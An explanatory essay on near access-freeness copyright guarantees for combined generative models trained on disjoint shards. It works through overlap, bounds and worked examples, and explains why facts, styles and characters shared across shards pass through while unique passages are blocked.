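# Disjoint documents and shared information in guarantees for combined AI models

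## How a guarantee is built from models trained on separate documents

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material after training on a large collection of examples. Mathematically, it is a probability distribution: given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, with the probabilities adding up to one. A language model works through a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026, *Anchored Decoding*). Anyone with access to these probabilities can draw a random output from the model. They can also compute how likely the model was to produce an output from another source, and methods that combine several models depend on this calculation.

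Training can push some of these probabilities far too high. Barak (2023), in *Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, gives the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model that completed the first page of the first Harry Potter book from its opening sentence. Developers can remove duplicate documents before training, which reduces such memorisation but does not end it. They can also leave out copyrighted works, though this somewhat lowers the model's quality. Or they can keep these works, divide the documents among several models, and favour outputs that all of the models would be reasonably likely to produce.

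Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) developed this approach for copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. They started from the law in the United States and many other countries, where a copyright holder who sues must show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. If two poets independently write the same poem, neither has copied the other. It therefore makes sense to compare a model with another model that had no access to the work.

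A developer divides the training collection into *shards*, with no document in more than one shard, and trains a separate *member model* on each. The *combined model* computes its output probabilities from those of the member models.

### How far two models agree

For a given prompt, the two member models, q1 and q2, assign probabilities q1(y) and q2(y) to each output y. Their *overlap*, Z, is the sum of the smaller of these two probabilities over all outputs. It equals one when the models assign identical probabilities, and zero when they have no possible outputs in common.

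Statisticians more often quote the *total variation distance*, TV, which is half the sum of the absolute differences |q1(y) − q2(y)|. It is also the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any one set of outputs. The two measures carry the same information. For any two numbers a and b, |a − b| = a + b − 2·min(a, b). Summing over all outputs, the a's add up to one and so do the b's, which gives 2·TV = 2 − 2Z, or

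Z = 1 − TV.

Unlike total variation, which compares two distributions, overlap can be measured across any number of them. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) define the overlap of a group of models as the sum, over all outputs, of the smallest probability that any model in the group assigns to that output.

### The split and the minimum

The construction of Vyas and colleagues has four steps.

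1. Remove duplicates from the collection and divide what remains into two shards.
2. Train q1 on the first shard and q2 on the second, with the same training algorithm.
3. For a given prompt, take the smaller of the two probabilities of each output.
4. Divide by Z, so that the results add up to one again.

In a formula, the combined model is

p(y) = min(q1(y), q2(y)) / Z.

In their own example, two copyrighted texts, C1 and C2, each occur once in the collection, C1 in the first shard and C2 in the second. Training goes badly, so q1 outputs C1 half the time and q2 outputs C2 half the time. The rest of the time, both models draw from the same distribution of ordinary outputs, which includes neither text. For a numerical version, suppose there are only two ordinary outputs, A and B, and they are equally likely.

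| Output | q1 | q2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The third column adds up to 0.5, so Z = 0.5. Neither member model alone protects against copying, but the combined model never outputs either memorised text. Barak describes these texts as spikes in the two distributions. Because the shards are disjoint, the spikes are in different places, and taking the minimum flattens both. (Other combining rules exist, including one that uses the square root of the product instead of the minimum.) The probabilities of A and B have doubled, and the guarantee has to account for this.

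### The promise and its proof

The guarantee is called *near access-freeness*, or NAF. For each protected work C, it needs a baseline called a *safe model*, written safe_C, which was trained without C. Retraining with C left out would produce one, but that takes a separate model for every protected work. With two shards, two models are enough. If C is in the first shard, q2 serves as its safe model, and if C is in the second, q1 does.

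A model p is k-NAF if, for every prompt, every protected work C and every output y,

p(y) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(y).

k is measured in bits. At k = 0 no output is more likely than under the safe model, at k = 1 an output can be up to twice as likely, and at k = 10 up to about a thousand times as likely. Vyas and colleagues also define a version that limits the average of log2(p(y)/safe_C(y)) instead of its maximum. That version needs an extra assumption to give a guarantee about particular outputs.

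From the maximum version the useful result follows at once. Let E be any set of outputs, for instance all those that a court would find substantially similar to C. Add up the inequality over every y in E:

p(E) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E).

The inequality holds for every set of outputs, including the set that counts as substantially similar, so the guarantee does not require a definition of substantial similarity.

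It remains to find k for the combined model. The smaller of two numbers is no larger than either of them, so min(q1(y), q2(y)) is at most q1(y) and also at most q2(y). Dividing by Z gives p(y) ≤ q1(y)/Z and p(y) ≤ q2(y)/Z. One of q1 and q2 is the safe model for C, and it does not matter which. Hence

k ≤ log2(1/Z), and p(E) ≤ safe_C(E) / Z.

In the example, Z is one half, so k is at most one bit. Output A is twice as likely under the combined model as under either member, so k is exactly one bit.

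The protection this gives depends on how small safe_C(E) is. For a long passage it should be tiny, because a model without access to the passage could reproduce it only by accident, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with length. Vyas and colleagues tested the construction on two language models of 350 million parameters each, trained on disjoint parts of a large collection of web text, applying the minimum rule to one token at a time. On average, the bound on k for a token was about 7 percent of the entropy, which is the average improbability of a token on a logarithmic scale. For models of 125 million parameters, it was about 13 percent. If those averages held throughout a passage, the combined model would retain most of the improbability of an accidental copy, and the copy would become less likely with every added token. Vyas and colleagues call this a crude interpretation, since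 k can be much higher at some tokens than at others. The combined model also had a slightly lower loss than its members, meaning that it predicted text slightly better.

For some prompts, the bound holds but gives no protection. If the user pastes the copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it, the safe model will print it too, so safe_C(E) is close to one. Vyas and colleagues accept this, comparing it to pasting a text into a word processor.

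The more troubling case uses a training algorithm from *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025), which files each document under a summary of its ideas and returns the document when a prompt matches the summary. Suppose only one document in the collection fits the summary, and it is in the first shard. Then q1 returns that document with certainty. The second model has no matching document, so it answers as an ordinary language model would and gives the document a probability of, for example, 2^−300. The minimum of the two models' probabilities is 2^−300 for this document and zero for every other output, so the sum of the minimums, Z, is also 2^−300. Dividing by Z raises the document's probability to one, and the combined model outputs the protected text every time. This is consistent with the theorem, because k is 300 bits and the bound is p(E) ≤ 2^300 · 2^−300 = 1. A guarantee of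 this kind therefore means little unless Z is stated for the prompts that matter.

When Z is exactly zero, the combined model does not exist, and no other distribution could meet the condition with a finite k. This is also a practical concern because even benign language models may overlap very little, as Kalai and colleagues point out.

The bound also applies to each prompt separately. Cohen proves that, for any k above zero, some models satisfy k-NAF and still let a user who sends enough prompts reconstruct the whole training collection. Each answer can leak up to k bits, and the leaks add up. Cohen constructed these models for the proof, so the result doesn't establish that ordinary training produces models that leak this way.

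### At most one document for each protected work

The proof relies on one of q1 and q2 being the safe model for C. This is true only if C appears in a single shard, so Vyas and colleagues assume that each protected work appears in at most one document of the collection.

If C1 is instead in both shards, and both models output it half the time with the same ordinary outputs for the rest, the two distributions are identical. Z is then 1 and the formula gives k = 0, the best possible score, yet the combined model outputs C1 half the time. The inequality p(y) ≤ q1(y)/Z still holds, but neither q1 nor q2 can be called safe, because both were trained on C1. This problem can't be detected from the output probabilities, so the assurance has to come from knowledge of the documents.

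The paper later relaxes the assumption by allowing a protected work to appear in up to m documents and dividing the collection into m + 1 shards. Because there are more shards than documents containing the work, at least one shard doesn't contain it, and the model trained on that shard is the safe one. The combined model takes the smallest of m + 1 probabilities, Z becomes the overlap of all m + 1 models, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The drawbacks are that each model trains on a smaller share of the data, and each added model can lower the minimum but not raise it. Choosing the number of shards also requires knowing m.

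Finding m is harder than deleting identical files, because a document can quote a work at length without resembling it as a whole. Vyas and colleagues suggest grouping documents by content or author to keep together works that might share protected material, though they expect any such grouping to be approximate. Cohen reports that several critics think this kind of deduplication is infeasible for the datasets used to train large models, and he agrees that the concern is justified. His own alternative guarantee requires something similar, a "golden" dataset in which at most one item derives from any given copyrighted work. Cohen and colleagues list disjoint training shards among the stringent requirements of earlier methods, and they do not use such shards. They keep near access-freeness, mainly in its average version, and their safe model is trained only on public-domain and openly licensed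 text.

### Separate documents can carry the same fact

Even if a developer fully solves the problem of copies, where the same work or part of it appears in more than one document, the shards can still contain the same information, and what both models know is not necessarily harmless or accidental.

*Document-level disjointness* means that no document appears in more than one shard, which a developer can verify from a list of files. *Information-level independence* means that a reader can learn nothing about one shard's content from another's. A list of files cannot establish this, and it almost never holds for documents about the same world.

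A small calculation shows how much the two differ. Suppose two reporters separately investigate a yes/no question whose answer is equally likely to be yes or no. They never meet or read each other's work. Each writes one document giving an answer, and each is right 90 percent of the time. The first document goes into one shard and the second into the other.

The reports agree when both are right, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, or both are wrong, with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they agree 82 percent of the time. Unrelated reports would agree 50 percent of the time. Someone who has read only the first document can predict the second with 82 percent accuracy, even though neither reporter copied anything.

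Information theory puts a figure on what the reports share. Before reading anything, a reader's uncertainty about the second report is that of a fair coin, one bit. After reading the first report the odds are 82 to 18, and the uncertainty that remains is

−0.82 · log2(0.82) − 0.18 · log2(0.18) ≈ 0.68 bits.

The difference, about 0.32 bits, is the *mutual information* of the two reports.

The reports are *conditionally* independent, given the fact. If the reader already knows that the answer is yes, the chance that both reports give yes is 0.81, the product of the two separate chances, and reading the first report no longer helps to predict the second. The reporters' errors are also independent, so a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. If the reader does not know the fact, the reports are not independent, because both depend on it. The chance that both give yes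 is then 0.41, but it would be 0.25 if they were independent.

Splitting a collection by document resembles holding a secret ballot. A secret ballot keeps voters from influencing one another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes can still be correlated because voters share evidence, concepts and circumstances. The correlation disappears only after conditioning on these common causes. Models trained on separate documents can likewise be correlated, because the documents can share information.

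The effect is moderate with one report per shard but grows quickly with more. For example, each shard could contain several independently written reports with the same 90 percent accuracy, and a reader of each shard could go by the majority.

| Reports in each shard | Majority is right | The two majorities agree | Information the majorities share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 97.2% | 94.6% | 0.70 bits |
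| 9 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.98 bits |

The two shards can share at most one bit about the question, since it has two equally likely answers. With nine independent reports in each shard, they share nearly all of it. By Condorcet's jury theorem, if individuals err independently and each is right more often than not, the probability that their majority is right approaches one as their number grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that limit as unrealistic, because real judges often share misleading evidence. This changes little for shards, because if every reporter relied on the same mistaken witness, both shards would share that falsehood just as they would share the truth.

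Better detection of copying would not have separated the two reports. *Data Fusion*, a 2015 work on reconciling conflicting databases, counts two sources as copying when they derive the same part of their data from a common source, directly or through intermediaries.

In the terms of *Data Fusion*, the two reporters are independent sources, and a filter that looks for copying should keep both documents. Agreement on the truth is weak evidence of copying. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) notes that sources that share false values are much more likely to depend on one another than sources that share true values. In the calculation above, 81 of the 82 percentage points of agreement are agreement on the truth.

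For a given item, near access-freeness requires only that at least one member model had no *source document*, meaning a document that copies, quotes, paraphrases or independently states the item, so that a model can learn it from there. The shards don't have to be independent in content. A careful developer can meet this condition for a passage from a novel. But if hundreds of people have separately written down a fact, a split into two shards will almost certainly leave a source document in each, and neither member model can then serve as the safe baseline. This gives a copyright holder no grounds for complaint, because copyright protects the form of a work but not the facts in it.

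The construction needs such common content. In the example of the two memorised texts, the combined model consisted entirely of the half of each distribution that both models had learned. If the shards were independent in content, any agreement between the member models would come from the training algorithm alone. Z would fall, and each halving of Z would raise the bound on k by one bit.

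## Calculate what happens to a unique passage and to a common fact

### A passage in one shard

Suppose a passage of 50 tokens appears in only one document, in the first shard. The model trained on that shard, q1, has memorised the passage and outputs it with probability 0.2. The other model, q2, could produce it only by accident. If q2 gives each successive token a probability of 1/4, it outputs the whole passage with probability (1/4)^50 = 2^−100. q1 spreads its remaining 0.8 over ordinary outputs in the same proportions as q2.

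| Output | q1 | q2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The passage | 0.2 | 2^−100 | 2^−100 | 1.25 · 2^−100 |
| All ordinary outputs | 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.8 | almost 1 |

The overlap Z is 0.8 + 2^−100, which is effectively 0.8, so k is log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32 bits. The combined model outputs the passage with probability 2^−100/0.8, about 10^−30. Dividing by Z makes the passage 25 percent more likely than under q2, but its probability is still negligible.

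Stronger memorisation changes little. If q1 output the passage 99 percent of the time, Z would be 0.01 and k about 6.6 bits, and the combined model would still output the passage with a probability below 10^−28. Z would have to fall to about 2^−93 for the combined model to output the passage 1 percent of the time.

Vyas and colleagues show that a developer can apply the rule without adding up the minimums over every possible text, which nobody can do. The developer draws a text y from q1, keeps it with probability q2(y)/q1(y), or always if that ratio is above one, and otherwise draws again. The kept texts follow the minimum rule exactly. In the example, every ordinary text is kept and the passage practically never is, so one draw in five is rejected. The share of draws kept is Z. If the overlap shrinks exponentially with the length of the output, as Kalai and colleagues warn it may, almost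 every draw would be rejected. Applying the rule to one token at a time is faster, but it divides by a new Z at every token, so the figures for complete texts don't apply.

The contrast between q1 and q2 is realistic for text that only one model has seen. Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, fine-tuned two copies of the language model LLaMa2 on separate sets of 3,000 stories, with 50 passes over each set to make the models memorise it. When they prompted one model with the openings of stories from its own set, its exact matches averaged about 1,316 characters in the worst 5 percent of cases, compared with about 23 for stories from the other set.

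But 2^−100 is an assumption about q2, and keeping the document out of q2's shard does not guarantee it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tested 151,598 50-token sequences that a model had memorised. The researchers filtered out training data that matched these sequences in runs of 10, 20 or 50 tokens, then retrained a 1.6-billion-parameter model from scratch. It still completed some of the sequences word for word. Over five repeated runs, which sequences it completed depended more on the training data than on randomness in training. If both q1 and q2 can complete a passage in this way, taking the minimum will not remove it.

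### A fact in both shards

Now suppose a question has two possible answers and many documents in each shard state the right one. The models assign slightly different probabilities to that answer.

| Answer | q1 | q2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

Here Z is 0.9, k is log2(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, and the combined model outputs the fact with probability 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89. With q2 as the baseline, the bound p(E) ≤ q2(E)/Z also gives 0.8/0.9, so it holds with equality. The bound does not protect the fact, because q2 learned it from its own shard and outputs it 80 percent of the time.

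The passage has a k of 0.32 bits and the fact has a k of 0.15, even though the combined model almost never outputs the passage and outputs the fact nearly nine times in ten. Ranking the two cases by k would therefore put them in the wrong order. The value of k rises when private content in one shard makes the models differ more, and falls when shared content makes them more alike.

With two possible answers, Z is one minus the difference between the models' probabilities for the right answer, so it does not depend on how high those probabilities are. If q1 gave the right answer a probability of 0.2 and q2 gave it 0.1, Z would again be 0.9 and k again 0.15 bits, but the combined model would give the right answer only 11 percent of the time. Judging protection therefore requires both k and the probability of the content under a baseline that really had no access to it.

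A small k even guarantees that shared content gets through. Vyas and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between the combined model and either member is no greater than the distance between the two members. They offer this as an assurance of quality, since the combined model cannot be much worse than its members if the members are alike. But total variation covers every set of outputs, including the set E of those that state a given fact, so

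p(E) ≥ q1(E) − (1 − Z),

and the same holds for q2. In the example this gives at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, whatever the developer hoped to block.

Facts of this kind are common in training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) searched several large text collections for documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For questions in TriviaQA, a standard set, they often found between 100 and 100,000 such documents. They checked a sample of 300 by hand, and a third were source documents, containing enough information to answer the question. At that rate, a question with 300 matching documents would have about 100 source documents.

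Halving the number of matching documents would only slightly reduce either model's knowledge. The accuracy of BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, rose from 25 percent to above 55 percent as the number of matching documents went from 10 to 10,000. That is roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase, so a model with half as many documents should lose about three points if accuracy rises steadily with the logarithm of the count. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) supports this assumption and reports a robust linear relationship of this kind for the open language model OLMo.

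Collecting the shards separately would not help much either. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by the number of matching documents in each of five collections, which different groups had gathered by different methods. The rank correlations between collections ran from 0.87 to 0.97, so a fact that is common in one is nearly always common in the others.

### The same fact in different words

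The minimum rule compares exact outputs, so it could in principle lose a fact that the models word differently. Suppose both models state a fact with probability 0.9, but q1 uses one phrasing more often and q2 the other.

| Output | q1 | q2 | Smaller of the two | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact, phrasing A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Fact, phrasing B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| Everything else | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.14 |

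Z is 0.7 and k is about 0.51 bits. The combined model assigns equal probability to the phrasings and states the fact with probability 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.

The small drop from 0.90 comes from the table's assumption that the models agree perfectly on everything else. If they also disagreed about how to word the other answers, in the same two-to-one ratio, the minimums for those answers would add up to 0.067 instead of 0.1. The fact would then have probability 0.6/0.667, which is 0.9 again. Disagreement about wording lowers Z, but it suppresses a fact only if the models disagree more about the wording of that fact than about the wording of the alternatives.

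In the extreme case where q1 puts its whole 0.9 on phrasing A and q2 puts its whole 0.9 on phrasing B, both minimums are zero and the fact disappears, with Z at 0.1 and k at 3.3 bits. But if each model gives the other's phrasing only a little probability, the combined model can still output the fact often. With 0.85 on each model's more likely phrasing and 0.05 on the other, the minimums for the fact add up to 0.1, and the combined model outputs it half the time.

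Language models learn facts in a form they can restate in other words. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) inserted invented biographies into training data, as exact copies for some models and paraphrases for others. The models trained on paraphrases could still supply the personal details in answer to new prompts. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the larger paraphrase-trained model, with eight billion parameters, did better than its counterpart trained on many exact copies. However, a model that had seen paraphrased questions from a multiple-choice test failed to answer the original questions. Still, if two shards word a simple fact about a person differently, that difference is unlikely to keep the fact out of the combined model.

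### What a random split does

Whether the content behaves like the passage or like the fact depends on which shards its source documents land in. Suppose n documents contain the content, and a developer assigns each one to one of two shards by tossing a coin. One shard ends up with none of them if the other n − 1 documents all land in the same shard as the first, which has probability (1/2)^(n−1).

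A similar calculation covers more shards. *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) works it out for a different purpose, to find how soon a series of deletion requests will affect every shard. With s shards, the chance that every shard receives at least one of the n documents is the sum, for i from 0 to s, of

(−1)^i · C(s, i) · (1 − i/s)^n,

where C(s, i) is the number of ways to choose i shards out of s. Subtracting the sum from one gives the chance that at least one shard has none.

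| Source documents | Chance that a shard has none, two shards | Chance that a shard has none, three shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.05 |

With two shards and 100 source documents for a fact, the chance that all the documents land in the same shard is about 10^−30, as small as the chance that the combined model outputs the unique passage. The calculation is the same for ten copies of a novel's first page and ten independent reports of a fact, but removing duplicates reduces the number of documents only for the copies.

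### More shards than source documents

Vyas and colleagues use m + 1 shards for content that appears in up to m documents. This guarantees that at least one member model was trained on none of those documents and can serve as the baseline.

Kandpal and colleagues showed that such a model lacks the fact. They sampled 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, removed all the matching documents from a large web collection, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on the rest. On questions that originally had many matching documents, it did much worse than a model trained on the full collection. Deleting the documents for these few hundred questions removed about 30 percent of the collection.

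How much one such model helps depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose the two-answer example has a third model, q3, which has no source document for the fact and gives each answer probability 0.5. The minimums are now 0.5 and 0.1, so Z is 0.6, and the combined model gives the right answer with probability 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83. The baseline is now legitimate, but it guesses right half the time, and the other two models still give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one.

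If there are a thousand possible answers, q3 gives each of them a probability of 0.001. Suppose q1 and q2 still give the right answer 0.9 and 0.8, and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. The minimum for the right answer is then 0.001, and the minimums for the 999 wrong answers add up to 0.1, so Z is 0.101. The combined model gives the right answer about 1 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent if only q1 and q2 are combined, and k rises from 0.15 bits to 3.3 bits. The method can therefore block a fact as well as a passage, if the fact is hard to guess and some shard has no source document for it.

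Splitting the data this way greatly weakens what each model can learn about common facts. With m = 1,000 there are 1,001 shards, each holding about 0.1 percent of the data, so a collection of 500 billion tokens would leave each model about 500 million. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on somewhat less, between 100 and 400 million distinct tokens, with repeated passes. The harm from having fewer distinct tokens grew with the size of the model, so a developer can't make up for tiny shards simply by training larger models. Their new training method helped about as much as 1.3 times more data would have, which is a small gain compared with a thousandfold cut in data.

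Researchers met the same problem in machine unlearning, which aims to remove a record's influence from a trained model. One approach splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so that deleting a record means retraining only one model. In the experiments of *Machine Unlearning* (2019), accuracy fell as the number of shards rose, and it fell further on complex tasks such as ImageNet classification. *SoK* (2026) also notes the extra work of training and maintaining more models. The minimum rule adds to this work because it needs a probability from every member for each output.

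Small shards also encourage the memorisation that the split is meant to neutralise. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts, with the same numbers of copies, into collections of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. Models trained on the smaller collection memorised the texts more strongly on nearly all the tests. A document in one of 1,001 shards makes up a thousand times as large a share of the training data as it did in the whole collection. That is far beyond the fivefold difference in their experiment, but the direction of the effect is clear. Each member puts more probability on its own documents and less on what it shares with the others, so Z falls.

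Even without extra memorisation, adding models can lower Z but never raise it. For a question with two answers, Z is one minus the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities that the models give the right answer, so one outlier among a thousand models can determine it. The proven bound is weaker for the version of near access-freeness that limits an average. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound of (m + 1) · log2(1/Z) for that version, with Z computed from geometric means instead of minimums. At Z = 0.9 and 1,001 shards, this is about 152 bits.

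Fewer shards may be enough, the paper notes, depending on the data. If 1,000 source documents fall at random into 300 shards, about 11 shards will on average receive none, and the chance that every shard receives at least one is below 1 in 10,000. Each model then trains on 0.33 percent of the data instead of the 0.1 percent it would get with 1,001 shards, but each protected item carries a small risk of failure. Neither choice is realistic for the most common trivia facts. With 100,000 source documents, guaranteeing a shard without any of them would require dividing 500 billion tokens among 100,001 models, or about five million tokens each.

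## Decide what has to be protected

Taking the minimum of two models' probabilities keeps only what both models have learned. Whether that is good depends on what someone wants to protect: a particular text, a whole work, an artist's style, a character or an idea. The formula doesn't determine this, so a person has to decide it before judging the guarantee.

### Expression and ideas

Copyright law distinguishes *expression*, the particular form an author gives to a work, from the *ideas* in it. The US Copyright Act of 1976 denies protection to any idea, procedure, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, however an author describes it. Cohen gives the example of a cookbook, whose text and pictures may be under copyright, although anyone can use its method of cooking a dish.

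*Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues, 2024) describes two cases in which courts allowed later works to borrow heavily from earlier ones. In *Baker v. Selden*, the Supreme Court let Baker publish a book on an improved book-keeping system that drew heavily on the charts, examples and descriptions in Selden's. In *Nichols v. Universal*, an appeals court let a film studio reuse much of the plot of a play, in which a Jewish father and an Irish father quarrel, their children marry, grandchildren arrive and the families reconcile. The court found this outline too general to belong to the playwright.

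Copyright does not protect facts either, although the 1976 Act does not list them among its exclusions. In *A Matter of Facts*, Silbey traces the rule to the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in *Feist v. Rural*, a dispute over a telephone directory, and finds that people still go to court over what counts as a fact. In one case, the heir of an autobiography's ghostwriter sued over a musical that told the same true story. The musical's makers won on appeal in 2020, partly because the autobiography had presented the disputed events as fact, so the heir could not later call them fiction.

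Copyright protection begins somewhere between a plot outline and an exact sentence, and the point varies from work to work. US courts filter out the unprotected elements of a work and compare only what remains. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as a scale from thin to thick protection. Protection is thin for a news article that mostly conveys facts, and covers only verbatim or nearly verbatim copying. A novel with well-developed characters has thick protection, so even a thorough rewording can infringe if it reproduces the characters, their relationships and the structure of the story.

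These distinctions affect both C and E in the inequality p(E) ≤ 2^k · safe_C(E). C determines which documents the safe model must not have seen, and E determines which outputs count as copies. For the news article, E contains little beyond the article's own wording, which a model without access would almost never produce by accident. For the novel, E also contains retellings in other words, which such a model is more likely to produce by accident. The inequality holds for both, but the bound is weaker for the novel because safe_C(E) is larger.

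### A single work as the unit

Vyas and colleagues ask whether C, in a model that generates images, should be one artwork or everything an artist has made. They choose the single artwork. If an output shows the influence of the artist's work as a whole but of no piece in particular, it has taken only a style, and nobody can hold copyright in a style. They therefore think of C as roughly the size of one output from the model. In their view, a model that picks up ideas and information from protected works is behaving correctly. (Privacy is different, because revealing someone's medical diagnosis does harm in any wording.)

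Suppose the collection contains ten paintings by one artist, and a developer splits it at random into two shards and trains a model on each. Each painting is in only one shard, so the combined model should almost never reproduce it. But both shards will almost certainly contain some of the ten, and if that is enough for both models to learn the artist's style, the combined model can imitate it. The guarantee does not protect the artist from such imitations, and copyright does not entitle the artist to that protection.

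The result changes if the developer groups documents by author before splitting them, as Vyas and colleagues suggest for works that may share protected material. All ten paintings then go into the same shard. If nobody else paints that way, the combined model loses the style along with the paintings. The way the developer groups documents can therefore affect whether the model keeps an unprotected style.

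Very short phrases may also need protection. Vyas and colleagues note that leaking a few bits of a work is unlikely to infringe copyright, and that the US Copyright Office regards names, titles and slogans as too short to protect. But Elkin-Koren and colleagues point out that copying even a short phrase, such as "E.T. Phone Home", may be unlawful if it captures the heart of a work. The guarantee doesn't help much here because a short phrase is not improbable enough. If a model without access to the work gave each of five tokens a probability of 1/4, it would output the phrase about once in a thousand attempts. At k = 3 bits, the combined model could output it up to once in 128 attempts.

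### Protected or not, rare or widespread

The outcome for any content depends on whether copyright protects it and how widely it is spread through the collection. In the table below, "rare" means that at least one member model had no source document for the content, and "widespread" means that every member model had at least one.

| | Rare | Widespread |
|---|---|---|
| **Protected** | A page from an obscure novel: blocked, as it should be | Snoopy, the cartoon dog: gets through, but should not |
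| **Unprotected** | One author's theory about a gangster: blocked without need | The boiling point of water: gets through, as it should |

The method was designed for the page from the novel, and it works there for the reasons given in the earlier calculation. It also handles the boiling point of water correctly, because nobody has a copyright claim to it.

The gangster is John Dillinger. Jay Robert Nash wrote books that gave a theory about Dillinger's capture and supported it with evidence such as physical differences between Dillinger and the corpse. CBS drew heavily on the books, and Nash sued. Elkin-Koren and colleagues recount that the court treated both the theory and the evidence as unprotected facts.

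Suppose only the first shard has a document stating this theory. Asked about Dillinger, q1 gives the theory half the time and q2 gives it one time in a thousand, and both spread their other answers in the same proportions. The minimums are 0.001 for the theory and 0.5 for everything else, so the combined model gives the theory with probability 0.001/0.501, or about 0.2 percent. A user of the combined model would hardly ever see the theory, even though CBS could lawfully build on it.

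No adjustment of the minimum rule would let the theory through and still block the page from the novel, because the rule uses only the probabilities under q1 and q2, and both texts have a high probability under q1 and a low one under q2. The developer can address this earlier, when preparing the data. Works whose copyright has expired need no protection, so both models can train on them. Elkin-Koren and colleagues accept that separating public from protected data can deal with expired copyrights. For an idea inside a protected book, somebody would have to restate it in new words and add the restatement to the other shard, which is possible for a few ideas but not for all the ideas in a large collection.

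### Characters that every model has seen

Copyright can protect a character across all the pictures and stories in which it appears. A popular character appears in many of them with the same recognisable features, so a model can learn to draw it without memorising any one picture. The legal scholar Matthew Sag calls this the "Snoopy problem".

Suppose a user asks for a cartoon beagle lying on the roof of a doghouse. q1 draws a recognisable Snoopy 70 percent of the time and q2 60 percent, and otherwise the models agree. The minimums are 0.6 for Snoopy and 0.3 for other dogs, which sum to a Z of 0.9, so k is about 0.15 bits. The combined model draws Snoopy with probability 0.6/0.9, or 67 percent.

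This can happen even if no drawing is in both shards. If each drawing counts as a separate work, the guarantee can hold for every drawing, but it does not hold for the character, because both models learned Snoopy from their own shards and neither can serve as the safe model. Adding shards until one must be free of Snoopy would take more models than there are pictures of him in the collection. Vyas and colleagues also mention getting a safe model by training only on data from before the work existed. Snoopy first appeared in 1950, so that model's training data would leave out the past three-quarters of a century.

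Haviv and colleagues cite experiments in which image models produced recognisable copyrighted characters from indirect or generic prompts. In their Super Mario example, anyone may draw a video-game plumber, but a picture that is still clearly Mario can infringe even after changes to his pose, style or surroundings. As far as they know, none of the pictures they show was in the training data.

Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney over their characters in June 2025, and Warner Bros. followed a few months later. The characters at issue include Darth Vader, Bart Simpson, Superman and Bugs Bunny, according to LiFO's *Το Midjourney ζητά από το Χόλιγουντ να αποκαλύψει πώς χρησιμοποιεί το ίδιο*, a Greek news report. The studios object to both the training and the pictures users can generate. They also say Midjourney could have built technical barriers against their characters,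 as it has for other kinds of content. Midjourney argues that US law permits training on publicly available images as fair use.

The case has not yet produced a ruling on whether such pictures infringe. In March 2026 the Supreme Court limited the liability of internet service providers for infringement by their customers, and Midjourney tried to use that ruling to narrow the lawsuit. The studios opposed this in August (Moreno, 2026, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Clough (2026) reports in *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* that on November 23 the judge indicated he was inclined to let the studios pursue their theory that Midjourney encouraged users to generate infringing images. In February, Haviv and colleagues, who write mainly about US law, knew of no decisive ruling on generated outputs. They attributed this largely to plaintiffs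 not producing enough evidence of infringing outputs.

Splitting the training documents would probably not have kept Darth Vader out of Midjourney's pictures. Blocking him would require a filter that recognises him or training data that doesn't include him.

### Too strict and too lenient

Elkin-Koren and colleagues argue that near access-freeness and *differential privacy* are both too strict and too lenient as tests for infringement. Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result. Both tests are too strict because they restrict the use of public-domain works, ideas, facts, and protected expression that a user may lawfully borrow. They are also too lenient, because protected expression can reach a model through copies, extracts and derivative works as well as through the original.

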